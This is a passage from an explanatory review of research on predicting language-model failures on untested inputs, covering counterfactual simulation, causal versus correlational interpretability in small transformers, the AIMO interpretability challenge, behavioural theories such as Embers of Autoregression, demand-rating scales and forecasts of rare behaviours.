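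The evidence from larger models is limited. On familiar city prompts, counterfactual simulation scored 0.877 for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with 0.649 for the best confidence score. The researchers did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required. The method has to run the model again for every verified prompt, so checking one answer against 20 prompts takes roughly 20 times as much computation as producing the answer.

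### Errors that pass through the mechanism

Counterfactual simulation should miss some errors. If the model wrongly places Cusco in Chile, the directions that hold the country will hold "Chile", the verified prompts will switch to "Chile" after the transplant, and the wrong answer will get a high score. The score measures whether the answer came through the usual mechanism, which can also pass on false beliefs.

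This may partly explain the weaker results on multiple choice. A poster by Huang and colleagues gives an algebra question about the degree of a field extension, whose answer is 4. With options labelled A to D, the model correctly chooses B. With the same options labelled Alpha to Delta, it chooses Delta, which is 6. The known mechanism for multiple choice tracks the position of the chosen option, so it might help detect an error caused by new labels, but it does not describe how the model does algebra. A model that cannot solve the problem may still store the position of a wrong option and output its label in the normal way.

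Huang and colleagues give a similar explanation. MMLU covers subjects from abstract algebra to international law, and they say the multiple-choice format its questions share gives them only a very incomplete account of what the model does.

They also checked whether better knowledge of a mechanism goes with better prediction of errors. They scored each candidate location by how often swapping its contents produced the expected answer, and compared this with how well it predicted correctness. The two generally rose together, but the relationship disappeared once the swaps worked nearly every time. Some activity in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these early quantities easily whether or not its answer is correct. Activity with a causal role is therefore a good predictor of errors only if it also differs between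 right and wrong answers.

### Detecting an error and deriving one

Gurnee and colleagues used their account of character counting to predict that `@@` might disrupt a line break before testing it. Counterfactual simulation can score a prompt only after the model has answered it, because the method uses the model's activity on that prompt and checks whether the verified prompts produce the same answer. Any mistake has therefore already happened by the time the method gives a score, although nobody may have noticed it yet.

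That can still be useful, because a company could run the check on each answer and send doubtful ones to a person. How well this worked would depend on how common errors were, which the balanced test sets do not show. For example, a threshold might catch 80 per cent of errors and wrongly flag 10 per cent of correct answers. If half the answers were wrong, 89 per cent of the flagged answers would be errors, but if 4 per cent were wrong, as with the longer Harry Potter passages, only 25 per cent would be.

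Knowing the mechanism is less useful for working out failures in advance. Someone who knows that the model stores a country at the last token of a city's name cannot deduce that examples from Suriname will do more harm than examples from Vietnam. Huang and colleagues discovered that by measuring the model's accuracy. To derive the failure without running the prompts, someone would also need to know how the examples interfere with the mechanism, which their account does not explain.

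Their study does contain a more general novel prediction. They located each mechanism using familiar prompts that the model had answered correctly, and tuned their methods only on familiar prompts. They then predicted that errors on changed prompts would tend to occur when the mechanism was not producing the answer. This prediction could have failed, but on several changes it was more accurate than strong alternatives. This is good evidence that the model's success on those prompts depends on the mechanism, but it is not the same as knowing beforehand which prompts will break the mechanism.

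### Results from code and images

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026), a later study of computer code, found a smaller and less consistent advantage. It used models to judge whether programs were correct, and tried to predict when their verdicts would be right. On familiar problems, internal activity predicted this far better than confidence did.

When the language changed, a probe on activity with a known causal role was the best predictor for the model Qwen3-Coder, with an AUC-ROC 0.04 higher than that of the best non-causal method. For another model, gpt-oss, no method was significantly better than the others. None of the signals for predicting verdicts transferred reliably from one benchmark to another.

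For Qwen3-Coder, the study compared directions chosen for their causal role with randomly chosen directions at the same layer. Under the change of language, the causal directions scored between 0.70 and 0.75, and the random ones scored between 0.48 and 0.61. A probe on all the activity at that layer scored 0.668. The causal search therefore identified directions that a random selection would usually miss. But their advantage over the probe on all the activity was much smaller than the gaps of more than 0.2 in Huang and colleagues' two best cases.

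*Inside-Out* applies a similar idea to vision transformers, which process images. It derives measures from a model's circuits to help users choose the best model for unlabelled images and monitor a model after release. These measures are meant to predict a model's overall performance, whereas counterfactual simulation evaluates one answer at a time.

### Olympiad problems with changed wording

A 2026 competition set a harder task, in which entrants make predictions about versions of a problem that they do not receive. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposed the competition as a way to distinguish robust reasoning from brittle shortcuts in models that solve difficult mathematics. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, accepted it as one of 16 competitions for that year (NeurIPS, 2026).

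AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad problems. In the interpretability challenge, an entry receives a problem, a model that solves it correctly, and the name of a type of change. The entry must predict whether the model will still be right after this type of change to the problem. The correct label is 0 if the model fails on most of the changed versions and 1 otherwise.

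The organisers write each solution as a short program so that they can generate new versions of the problem and calculate the right answers. One problem gives the three sides of a triangle and asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator of a certain length, written as a fraction. The program gives 751 for BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39, and 1147 for BC = 10, CA = 12 and AB = 4.

Other changes rephrase the problem, rename its variables, move it to a different subject, or add typos or irrelevant information. Experts also make misleading edits that don't change the answer, and write versions that can't be solved because a premise is missing.

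Some of these changes affect strong models. In examples that Štefánik and colleagues selected, rephrasing the triangle problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100 to 60 per cent, and typos in another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60 to 30 per cent. These are individual cases, so they do not show how often such drops occur.

The organisers plan to use 180 problems, with 150 for training and 30 private ones for the final test. Pairing these with at least eight models would give about 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. The organisers leave out cases where the model's behaviour is not clear-cut, which should make the task somewhat easier than auditing a model in practice.

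Before the competition, they tried two simple methods on a sample of cases from DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on internal activity at the last token of the problem | 58.37% (± 7.5) |
| Classifier using the model's uncertainty as it writes out its reasoning | 69.23% (± 10.13) |

The probe is barely distinguishable from guessing, given its margin of error. The uncertainty classifier scores higher, but the two margins overlap, so it may not be better than the probe. Neither method uses a known mechanism, so the results don't conflict with those of Huang and colleagues, who also found that a last-token probe can predict poorly when the input changes. Counterfactual simulation would be difficult to test directly on olympiad problems, because nobody has as complete an account of the mechanism for solving them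 as for naming a city's country.

This task is closer to predicting an untested failure than counterfactual simulation is. An entry can examine the model while it solves the original problem correctly, but must predict what will happen on different text. But a high score would not by itself show that someone understood the model's reasoning, because the rules allow entries to use output probabilities and other statistics that require no knowledge of the internals. An entry might also learn which models tend to be fragile, since the public validation set covers every type of model in the private test. The organisers plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each type of change, which would help reveal such shortcuts.

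The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website lists an entry deadline of 25 October 2026 and a workshop on 11 December. The organisers had not published any results by early October.

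## Can an internal pattern predict behaviour without causing it?

An internal pattern can predict what a model will do on new inputs even if it doesn't help cause that behaviour. Li and colleagues found such patterns in small transformers that label bracket strings and in others that form English questions. In some of the bracket models, a pattern that usually accompanied correct nesting made the model worse at it. Predictions of nesting based on that pattern would usually have been right, even though the pattern wasn't the mechanism.

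Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024) presented an early version of the bracket study in the workshop paper *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*. They meant it to challenge the common view among interpretability researchers that only causal intervention can explain a model's behaviour.

### Training 270 bracket checkers

The training strings fit both the equal-count rule and the nesting rule, so a model could learn either. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of attention heads per layer (two or four), and the weight decay, a setting that pushes weights towards zero during training. They trained 15 models on each of the 18 combinations, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the strings. All 270 models reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings.

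They then tested every model on 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but don't nest properly. A model labels them all False if it checks nesting, and all True if it only counts brackets. The share labelled False is therefore the model's nesting score, from 0 to 100 per cent.

Sixty-six models scored exactly 0, and 61 of those had a single layer. Twenty-eight models, all with two or three layers, scored at least 90 per cent, but only three of them scored 100.

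Another 18 models, all with one layer and no weight decay, labelled a test string True if it began with an opening bracket and False otherwise. They can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have mislabelled half of the False ones. Li and colleagues think the rule is left over from an early stage of training, and that the models learn to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, part of a model can have no visible effect on familiar inputs and still determine the answer on new ones.

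### Heads that track violations

Each model gives its answer at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head pays from that marker to each bracket. A violation is a position where the running balance *d*(*j*), the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones, is below zero. Let *a*(*j*) be the head's attention to position *j*. The head tracks violations on a string if there is some threshold *t* for which one of these holds at every position:

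*a*(*j*) ≥ *t* exactly when *d*(*j*) < 0, or *a*(*j*) ≥ *t* exactly when *d*(*j*) ≥ 0

A head counts as a tracking head if it does this on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both violations and other positions. Many of the False training strings contain both, so researchers can find these heads without using any string on which the two rules disagree.

Nearly all tracking heads are of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads attend to the violations if the string ends with a negative balance, and to the other positions if it doesn't.

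| String | Running balance | Violation-detecting head attends to | Sign-matching head attends to | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | positions 3 and 4 | positions 3 and 4 | training |
| `))((((` | −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | positions 1 to 3 | positions 4 to 6 | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | position 3 | positions 1, 2 and 4 | new input only |

Of the models with a tracking head on familiar strings, 81 per cent had only the sign-matching type, 9 per cent only the violation-detecting type, and 8 per cent had both. No model had a tracking head in its first layer.

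### Predicting the rule from the heads

Li and colleagues expected models with tracking heads to follow the nesting rule on new strings, and most did. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a tracking head labelled more than half of the test strings False, the label the nesting rule gives. But only 68 per cent of the models that labelled most test strings False had a tracking head.

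One reason is that a transformer can check nesting without selective attention. If a head in the first layer attends evenly to everything up to position *j*, it can compute an average in which each opening bracket counts as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. That average is negative exactly when the running balance is negative. The model can flag the positions where this happens, and a head in the next layer can check for flags by averaging over the whole string. This method needs two layers of attention, which fits the finding that no one-layer model learned the nesting rule.

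The competing forecast comes from someone who knows how a model was trained but has not looked inside it. Li and colleagues used AUC-ROC to compare how well three predictors separate nesting models from the rest.

| Information used | Models with familiar training settings | Models with unfamiliar training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model has a tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
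| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The first column of results comes from fitting the predictors on 150 randomly chosen models and testing them on the other 120, repeated 50 times. The training settings predicted best, partly because one-layer models never nest, so anyone who knows the number of layers can predict a third of the models correctly without examining their internals.

For the last column, they left out all 30 models that shared one combination of depth and weight decay, and fitted the predictors on the rest. Predictions from the training settings were then little better than guessing, while the heads were still informative. The heads also helped predict behaviour among models with the same settings. In each multilayer combination that produced varied behaviour, the median nesting score of models without a tracking head was no higher than the bottom quartile for models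 with one.

The attention statistics predicted slightly better than the heads, although they measure things unrelated to nesting, such as how much attention falls on the last tenth of the positions and how large the largest attention weight is. The accuracy of the forecast therefore doesn't show that "tracking violations" is the right description of what the heads do. But a program can use these statistics only after somebody has tested many other models on the new strings, while the idea that tracking goes with nesting allowed a forecast before any such test.

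The held-out models were also not a fully independent test of the heads, because Li and colleagues had described the head types by studying all 270 models, including the held-out ones.

### Forming English questions

They then studied 79 larger models that turn statements into yes/no questions. Each has six layers and about 19 million parameters, and the models differ essentially only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data.

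The correct question form of "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" is "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would produce "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" In the training sentences, the main auxiliary always comes first, so both rules give the right question.

The researchers looked for an attention head in the first three layers that attends to the main auxiliary when the model has to start the question. The head had to give that word more than 0.2 of its attention on at least 80 per cent of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head. Its presence predicted which models would move the main auxiliary on new sentences, with an AUC-ROC of 0.76.

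The precision and recall that Li and colleagues report imply that about 45 of the 59 models with the head (76 per cent) mostly followed the correct rule, compared with 8 of the 20 without it (40 per cent). Predicting the correct rule for every model would have been right for 67 per cent of them.

The head may also be mislabelled. The main auxiliary comes first in every familiar sentence, so a head that attends to the first auxiliary would pass the same test. Some of the 14 models that had the head and still followed the wrong rule may contain this kind of head.

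### Removing the attention patterns

To test whether the bracket models rely on their tracking heads, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. They ablated all the heads at once so that they changed every model in the same way, whether it had no tracking heads or several.

Ablation lowered the nesting scores of models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help to check nesting, but raised the scores of models with sign-matching heads. Both types of head are associated with nesting to about the same degree, but only the violation-detecting heads seem to support it. Scores changed in the same directions when the researchers replaced each head's attention with its average pattern and, by smaller amounts, when they ablated one head at a time.

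The table of strings suggests how a sign-matching head could lead the model to a wrong answer. On a familiar string with a negative final balance, the head attends to the violations. On a familiar string with a positive final balance, the total alone shows that the answer is False. But every string in the new test has a final balance of zero, so the head attends to the positions that look valid and away from the ones that should make the model answer False. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a part that malfunctions on new strings, but they do not establish the cause.

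Ablation can also mislead by putting a model into a state that never occurs in normal use. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments in which setting heads to zero made internal activity four to five times larger than normal in deep models. In the bracket test the right answer is always False, so damage that made a model output False more often would raise its score even if it were no better at judging nesting. Such damage is unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy hardly changed on familiar strings, for half of which the right answer is True.

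A more serious qualification is that the opposite effects depend on sorting the heads by what they do on the new strings. When the researchers sort them by what they do on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, ablation tends to lower the nesting score for both types. A quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings become violation-detecting on new ones, which probably explains part of the difference. So the researchers could identify the sign-matching heads that work against nesting only after running the new strings. Many of the heads used for the advance forecast may have been raising the nesting score.

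The question models are a clearer case of prediction without causation, because the researchers identified their heads using only familiar sentences. The heads predicted the rule, but ablating them changed the average probability of moving the main auxiliary by less than one percentage point, and all 59 models stayed perfect on familiar sentences. Ablation did not cause a reversal like the one in the bracket models. Li and colleagues say that reversal shows only that such cases exist.

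### Causal roles that change with the data

Flattening all the attention patterns in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar strings by less than 1 per cent on average, and the size of that effect poorly predicted the effect on new strings. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. This may be partly because nearly all the effects on familiar strings were tiny, leaving little variation to compare.

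Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup circuits that make up for a missing part on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. They conclude that finding no effect from ablating a component on familiar data is only weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

The problem may be less severe for milder changes. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ablated single features in a model choosing the right name, then repeated the test on sentences with different places and objects. Ablating a feature lowered the model's preference for the name it favours, measured as a logit difference, by an average of 0.89 on the original sentences and 0.79 on the new ones. Some features had a slightly larger effect on the new sentences and others a smaller one. A researcher could have safely extrapolated the average effect, but not the effect of every feature.

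Anani and colleagues tested something similar in image models. They searched for one circuit using standard photographs and another using altered or unusual images of the same kinds of object, then measured how many components the two circuits shared. Circuits from their more cautious method, which keeps only components that most searches find, usually overlapped more than ordinary circuits did. On a set of anomalous images, the overlap varied widely for both methods.

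### Barometers and storms

A falling barometer predicts a storm because low air pressure lowers the needle and also helps bring the storm. Pushing the needle down does not bring rain. A tracking head could predict nesting in the same way if something else in the model or its training tends to produce both.

Suppose half of a population of models learns to compute the running balance somewhere in the network. Of these, 80 per cent also develop a tracking head and, independently, 90 per cent follow the nesting rule. Of the other half, 10 per cent develop the head and, independently, 10 per cent follow the rule. Then 81 per cent of the models with the head will follow the rule, compared with 25 per cent of those without it. But the heads have no effect on behaviour in this example, so removing them would not change how many models follow the rule.

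The model should label `())(` False whether the head implements nesting or is a by-product of learning to nest, so a correct forecast can't distinguish between these explanations. If both give that result a probability of 0.9, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them don't change. A correct forecast is still evidence against the view that the head has no connection with nesting.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that one can build a bracket model whose final output ignores its attention entirely, so its attention patterns could look meaningful without affecting the output. Trained models can come close to this. The paper includes a one-layer model with more than 90 per cent accuracy in which every attention pattern that looked interpretable was misleading.

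Li and colleagues give an instrumentalist account of what they understood about a model when they correctly predicted that it would nest. Instrumentalists regard a scientific theory as a tool for predicting observations, whether or not it describes anything real. On this view, tracking heads provide a form of understanding if they reliably indicate which rule a model will follow, whatever the heads do. Li and colleagues claim to know roughly what procedure a model follows, but not which parts carry it out. They compare their method to studies of twins, which can reveal the influence of genes without altering any. Editing a single gene may be less informative, because it can disrupt unrelated processes.

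Realists think that a successful science describes things that exist, including things nobody can observe directly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) includes this view in its definition of the field, which requires explanations to describe real things in the network, trace causes and be open to refutation. A pattern that predicts nesting without contributing to it would be a symptom, and a realist would still want to know what produces the nesting. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that realists need more evidence, because identifying the true algorithm requires ruling out every other algorithm that fits.

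*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a model that refuses harmful requests to explain which claims different kinds of evidence justify. If some internal activity correlates with refusals, a researcher may claim that refusal can be read from that activity. To claim that the activity influences refusals, the researcher has to change it and see whether refusals change. Even then, the experiment covers only the conditions tested, and gives little evidence about whether the activity would stop a new kind of attack. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them.

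### Flagging, repairing and extrapolating

The difference between a symptom and a cause has practical consequences, even if the dispute between instrumentalists and realists over tracking heads does not. Those consequences depend on what an engineer wants to do.

An internal pattern can flag suspect models without causing their failures. An engineer with 79 question models and little time could test the 20 without the head first, even though the head does nothing, because about 12 of them fail, compared with 14 of the other 59. But the warning is crude, because more than half of the failures are in models that have the head.

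*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach for image models. The paper compares it to using blood pressure or cholesterol to predict illness before anyone understands the biology. A network's internal activity on many pictures of one type of object forms a cloud of points. Chou and colleagues found that networks transferred poorly to new types of object if training had compressed these clouds too much, even when their accuracy on familiar pictures was almost the same as that of other networks.

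They then took well-known image networks that have two published versions, the newer of which is more accurate on the original task. They used two measures of compression to predict which version would do better on nine other image datasets. The predictions were right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73 per cent), while choosing the version with the higher original accuracy was right in only 37 per cent.

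A simpler rule, always choosing the older version of a network, would have done nearly as well as the compression measures. It would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons, and the measures favoured the older version of every network except one. But the measures gave a reason to choose the older, less accurate version, which few people would choose without one.

Repairing a model requires knowing what causes its behaviour. An engineer who noticed that nesting models tend to have sign-matching heads might strengthen such a head to make a model nest better. The ablation results suggest this could make it worse. In the question models, strengthening the head might do nothing. An instrumentalist can accept all this, because "the score will rise if I strengthen this head" is a prediction about something observable. But the prediction is about an intervention, and a correlation between heads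 and rules in unaltered models doesn't support it.

Extrapolating from a symptom is harder because the symptom stays useful only as long as whatever links it to the behaviour stays in place, and someone who doesn't know the link can't tell when it will break. Chou and colleagues' measures predicted transfer to new types of object, but not to blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures of familiar ones, for which ordinary accuracy was the best predictor. Joshi and colleagues use this kind of failure to argue against judging interpretability only by practical success. A method's success on one task supports its use elsewhere only if the evidence rules out explanations that would work on the first task and fail on the next.

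This argument is sound, but it does not show that causal evidence extrapolates better. In Li and colleagues' bracket models, causal effects on familiar strings were a poor guide to causal effects on new ones, but the mere presence of a head still helped predict which models would follow a rule. Huang and colleagues found the opposite with Llama, where activity with a known causal role predicted errors on changed prompts better than other activity did. However, they were predicting which of a single model's answers would be wrong, rather than comparing many models.

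### One large model

Li and colleagues could connect heads with rules because they had trained and tested hundreds of models. If engineers at a company that had trained only one large language model found a head that seemed to track grammatical structure, they could not check how often models with that head handle unfamiliar sentences correctly. The 96 per cent figure for bracket models applies to small transformers trained on one task, and Li and colleagues warn that both random variation and individual heads may matter less at larger scales.

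Attempts to forecast a single model's behaviour by reading its internal activity have had mixed results. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, AI agents tried to predict how edits to a prompt would change a language model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than agents that saw only the transcript.

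Researchers who lack the population of models they need may sometimes be able to use one that is easier to train. Chou and colleagues first found their link between compression and poor transfer in networks they had trained themselves on small images, then used it successfully on published networks that other people had trained in different ways. Nobody has shown that a link between attention heads and rules found in small transformers also holds in a large language model. Until someone does, a prediction about the large model needs evidence from that model, such as an account of how the head affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues had such an account when they predicted that `@@` would disrupt Haiku's line breaks, and they needed only one model to test the prediction.

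## Can a purely behavioural theory predict untested failures too?

Researchers can use theories of behaviour to predict a model's untested failures without looking inside the model, and some of these predictions have been more widely tested than the one about `@@`.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, show how little an average score can predict. DeepSeek-R1 averages 79.8 per cent on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. That average gives every problem the same chance of success, however hard it is, so it predicts which problems the model will get wrong no better than guessing (an AUC-ROC of 0.5). A behavioural theory, by contrast, identifies a feature of the inputs that makes errors more likely. "It makes more mistakes as the number of carries grows" is a theory, because anyone can test it on longer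 sums than the model has been given.

### Reasoning from the training task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derived their theory from how engineers train language models, which is mainly to predict the next word of internet text. They borrowed the approach from the study of animals and people. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them again, so a biologist would expect the bird to have a good spatial memory. In tests it does better than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds.

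A system that learned by predicting internet text should do best on whatever is common in that text. McCoy and colleagues turned this into three hypotheses:

- Models do worse on rare tasks than on common ones, even if the rare task is no more complicated.
- Models do worse when the correct answer is an improbable piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
- Models sometimes do worse when the input is improbable, but this matters less than the probability of the answer.

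They explain the second hypothesis with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | prompt) ∝ P(prompt | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the prompt, and the second measures how common the answer is as a piece of text. Suppose a model has to decode a sentence that ends "a bridge of their owl". A perfect decoder would give "own" a fit of zero, so it would not matter how common the word is. But a slightly imperfect decoder might give "owl" a fit of 0.9 and "own" 0.1. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely to end that sentence, it is about 111 times as probable as the right answer. (These numbers are invented.) McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's errors should look as if it did this calculation, not that it actually does.

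They analyse the process that produced the model instead of the model itself. Their theory is behavioural in that it predicts which inputs will cause errors without identifying the parts responsible, but they did not have to fit it to a list of past errors. Information about training can be a strong alternative to information about internals, as it was for bracket models with familiar training settings.

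### What GPT-4 got wrong

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's main models, on eleven tasks. Most of the tasks can be done with a simple procedure that works equally well for common and rare cases. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

| What varies | Task | Expected to be easier | Expected to be harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Form an acronym | from first letters: 76% | from second letters: 3% |
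| Task | Apply a formula | (9/5)*x* + 32, Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | (7/5)*x* + 31: 0% |
| Task | Sort words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
| Answer | Decode a cipher | ordinary sentence: 51% | scrambled, unlikely words: 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | ordinary sentence: 97% | scrambled, unlikely words: 53% |
| Input | Encode a cipher | ordinary sentence: 21% | scrambled, unlikely words: 11% |
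| Input | Give a public figure's birthday | often mentioned online: 99% | rarely mentioned: 23% |

The cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so there are 25 versions. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common online than the rest. A shift of 1 is the simplest to explain, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the sentences encoded with each of these three shifts, and less than 3 per cent of those encoded with each of the other 22. The chance of picking these three shifts at random is 1 in 2,300.

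A better rival forecast is based on the idea that longer shifts are harder because they take more counting. On that view, a shift of 2 should be about as easy as shifts of 1 and 3. But GPT-4 scored 82 per cent with a shift of 1, 2 per cent with a shift of 2, and 76 per cent with a shift of 3.

Sorting numbers provided a similar check. Web pages mention ascending and descending order for numbers about equally often, so McCoy and colleagues' theory predicts that a model should be about equally accurate at both. If reverse order were simply harder, whatever the training text contains, accuracy should be clearly lower for descending order. GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on ascending order and 80 per cent on descending order.

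In one experiment, the theory implied which wrong answers the models would give. The researchers took ordinary sentences, changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one, and encoded the sentences in a cipher. When decoding them, both models gave the likelier original word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 decoded "of their owl" as "of their own", and "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". Someone who believed only that models are bad at ciphers would find it hard to guess these errors.

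Some of the predictions were less risky. Machine-learning researchers already expected networks to do better at things they had seen more often, and McCoy and colleagues cite a 2022 study finding that models do arithmetic better with numbers that are common in their training data. So a well-informed sceptic could have predicted much of the first hypothesis. The third hypothesis is only that improbable inputs sometimes matter, which is hard to refute. In the counting tests, GPT-4 was slightly better at counting emojis than letters, and GPT-3.5 was slightly better at counting rare words than common ones, both contrary to expectation. The theory also doesn't explain the order of GPT-4's results on the three common ciphers. The model did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers examined.

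### The same test on a reasoning model

GPT-4 was trained mainly to predict the next word. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, was also trained to solve problems step by step before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

The answer's probability still affected o1's accuracy. On ciphers, o1 decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable. It also scored higher on probable answers in the three other tasks in this comparison.

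On the original tests, o1 did about as well on rare versions of a task as on common ones. It formed acronyms correctly from first letters 100 per cent of the time and from second letters 99.9 per cent of the time. GPT-4 had managed 3 per cent with second letters.

McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When every word in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers with shifts of 13 and 12, it scored similarly for probable sentences but did better with 13 for less probable ones. o1 also produced far more tokens while working on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, although its accuracy was nearly identical. On three of the five pairs of tasks, however, there was almost no difference in tokens.

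The follow-up supports the theory less strongly than the original experiments did. Before giving the results, McCoy and colleagues say that o1 might escape the old limitations because of its new training, or might keep them because it probably also learned from next-word prediction, so either outcome would have fitted the theory. When the first results on rare tasks showed no gap, they could say that the tests were too easy, which would protect the theory from nearly any good score. But they then tested that explanation on new inputs, and the results supported it.

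Much stronger models have since replaced o1 and GPT-4, so the percentages are out of date. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some versions of these tasks are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do them. They suggested that letting a model run code might remove the problem, since a program that shifts letters works the same way however probable the sentence is.

### Rating what a question demands

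McCoy and colleagues predicted differences between groups of questions, whereas Zhou and colleagues try to predict whether a particular model will answer a particular question correctly.

They wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, and understanding what other people think. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more, with a description and examples for every level. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. A puzzle about someone's false belief might get 4 for understanding other people and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which separates open questions from multiple choice.

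The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2.

For their actual forecasts, they trained a program to predict a model's success from all 19 ratings. They compared it with two predictors that used the question's text. One averaged standard numerical representations of the question's words, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained for the purpose. The table gives the AUC-ROC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate models.

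| Questions used for the test | Demand ratings | Word representations | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the trained Llama does as well as the ratings, but it took 300 hours of computation per model, while the ratings program took four seconds. The ratings are most useful when the questions come from an unfamiliar benchmark. On those questions, the predictor based on word representations does slightly worse than guessing, which suggests that it had learned to recognise particular benchmarks.

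This is a proper test on new questions, and it covers a far wider range of tasks than any mechanism described so far. The predictions are less accurate for models that reason step by step. For GPT-4o, the AUC-ROC falls from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks, but for o1 it falls from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues think this is because their collection has too few questions that are hard enough for the best models, and that a more varied collection would restore the accuracy. They may be right, but they proposed this explanation after they had measured the drop.

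*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). *ADeLe*, an article from Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports about 88 per cent accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure looks very like the AUC-ROC of 0.88 and 0.87 that the preprint reports for those two models on familiar tasks. If so, it doesn't mean that 88 per cent of the forecasts were right, or that the tasks were unfamiliar. *Scales++* (2025), by other researchers, uses 16 of the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, so that evaluation takes fewer resources.

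The ratings describe demands that people recognise, which limits the failures they can predict. A rater would probably give the bracket strings `()()` and `())(` nearly identical scores, although a model that only counts brackets gets the first right and the second wrong. The same goes for ciphers with shifts of 2 and 3, except perhaps on the atypicality scale, which rates how unusual a question is.

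### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will miss them. If a tester runs 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If users send a million similar prompts a day, a rate just under that limit could still produce about 300 failures a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to get more information from each prompt. A model may have a small chance of responding badly to a prompt even if it responds safely every time a tester tries it. The paper calls this chance the elicitation probability, and uses the highest probabilities in a sample of prompts to forecast behaviour at a larger scale.

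The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a tester measures this probability for 1,000 prompts.

| Share of prompts | Chance of the bad response is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (extrapolated) | 1 in 10 |

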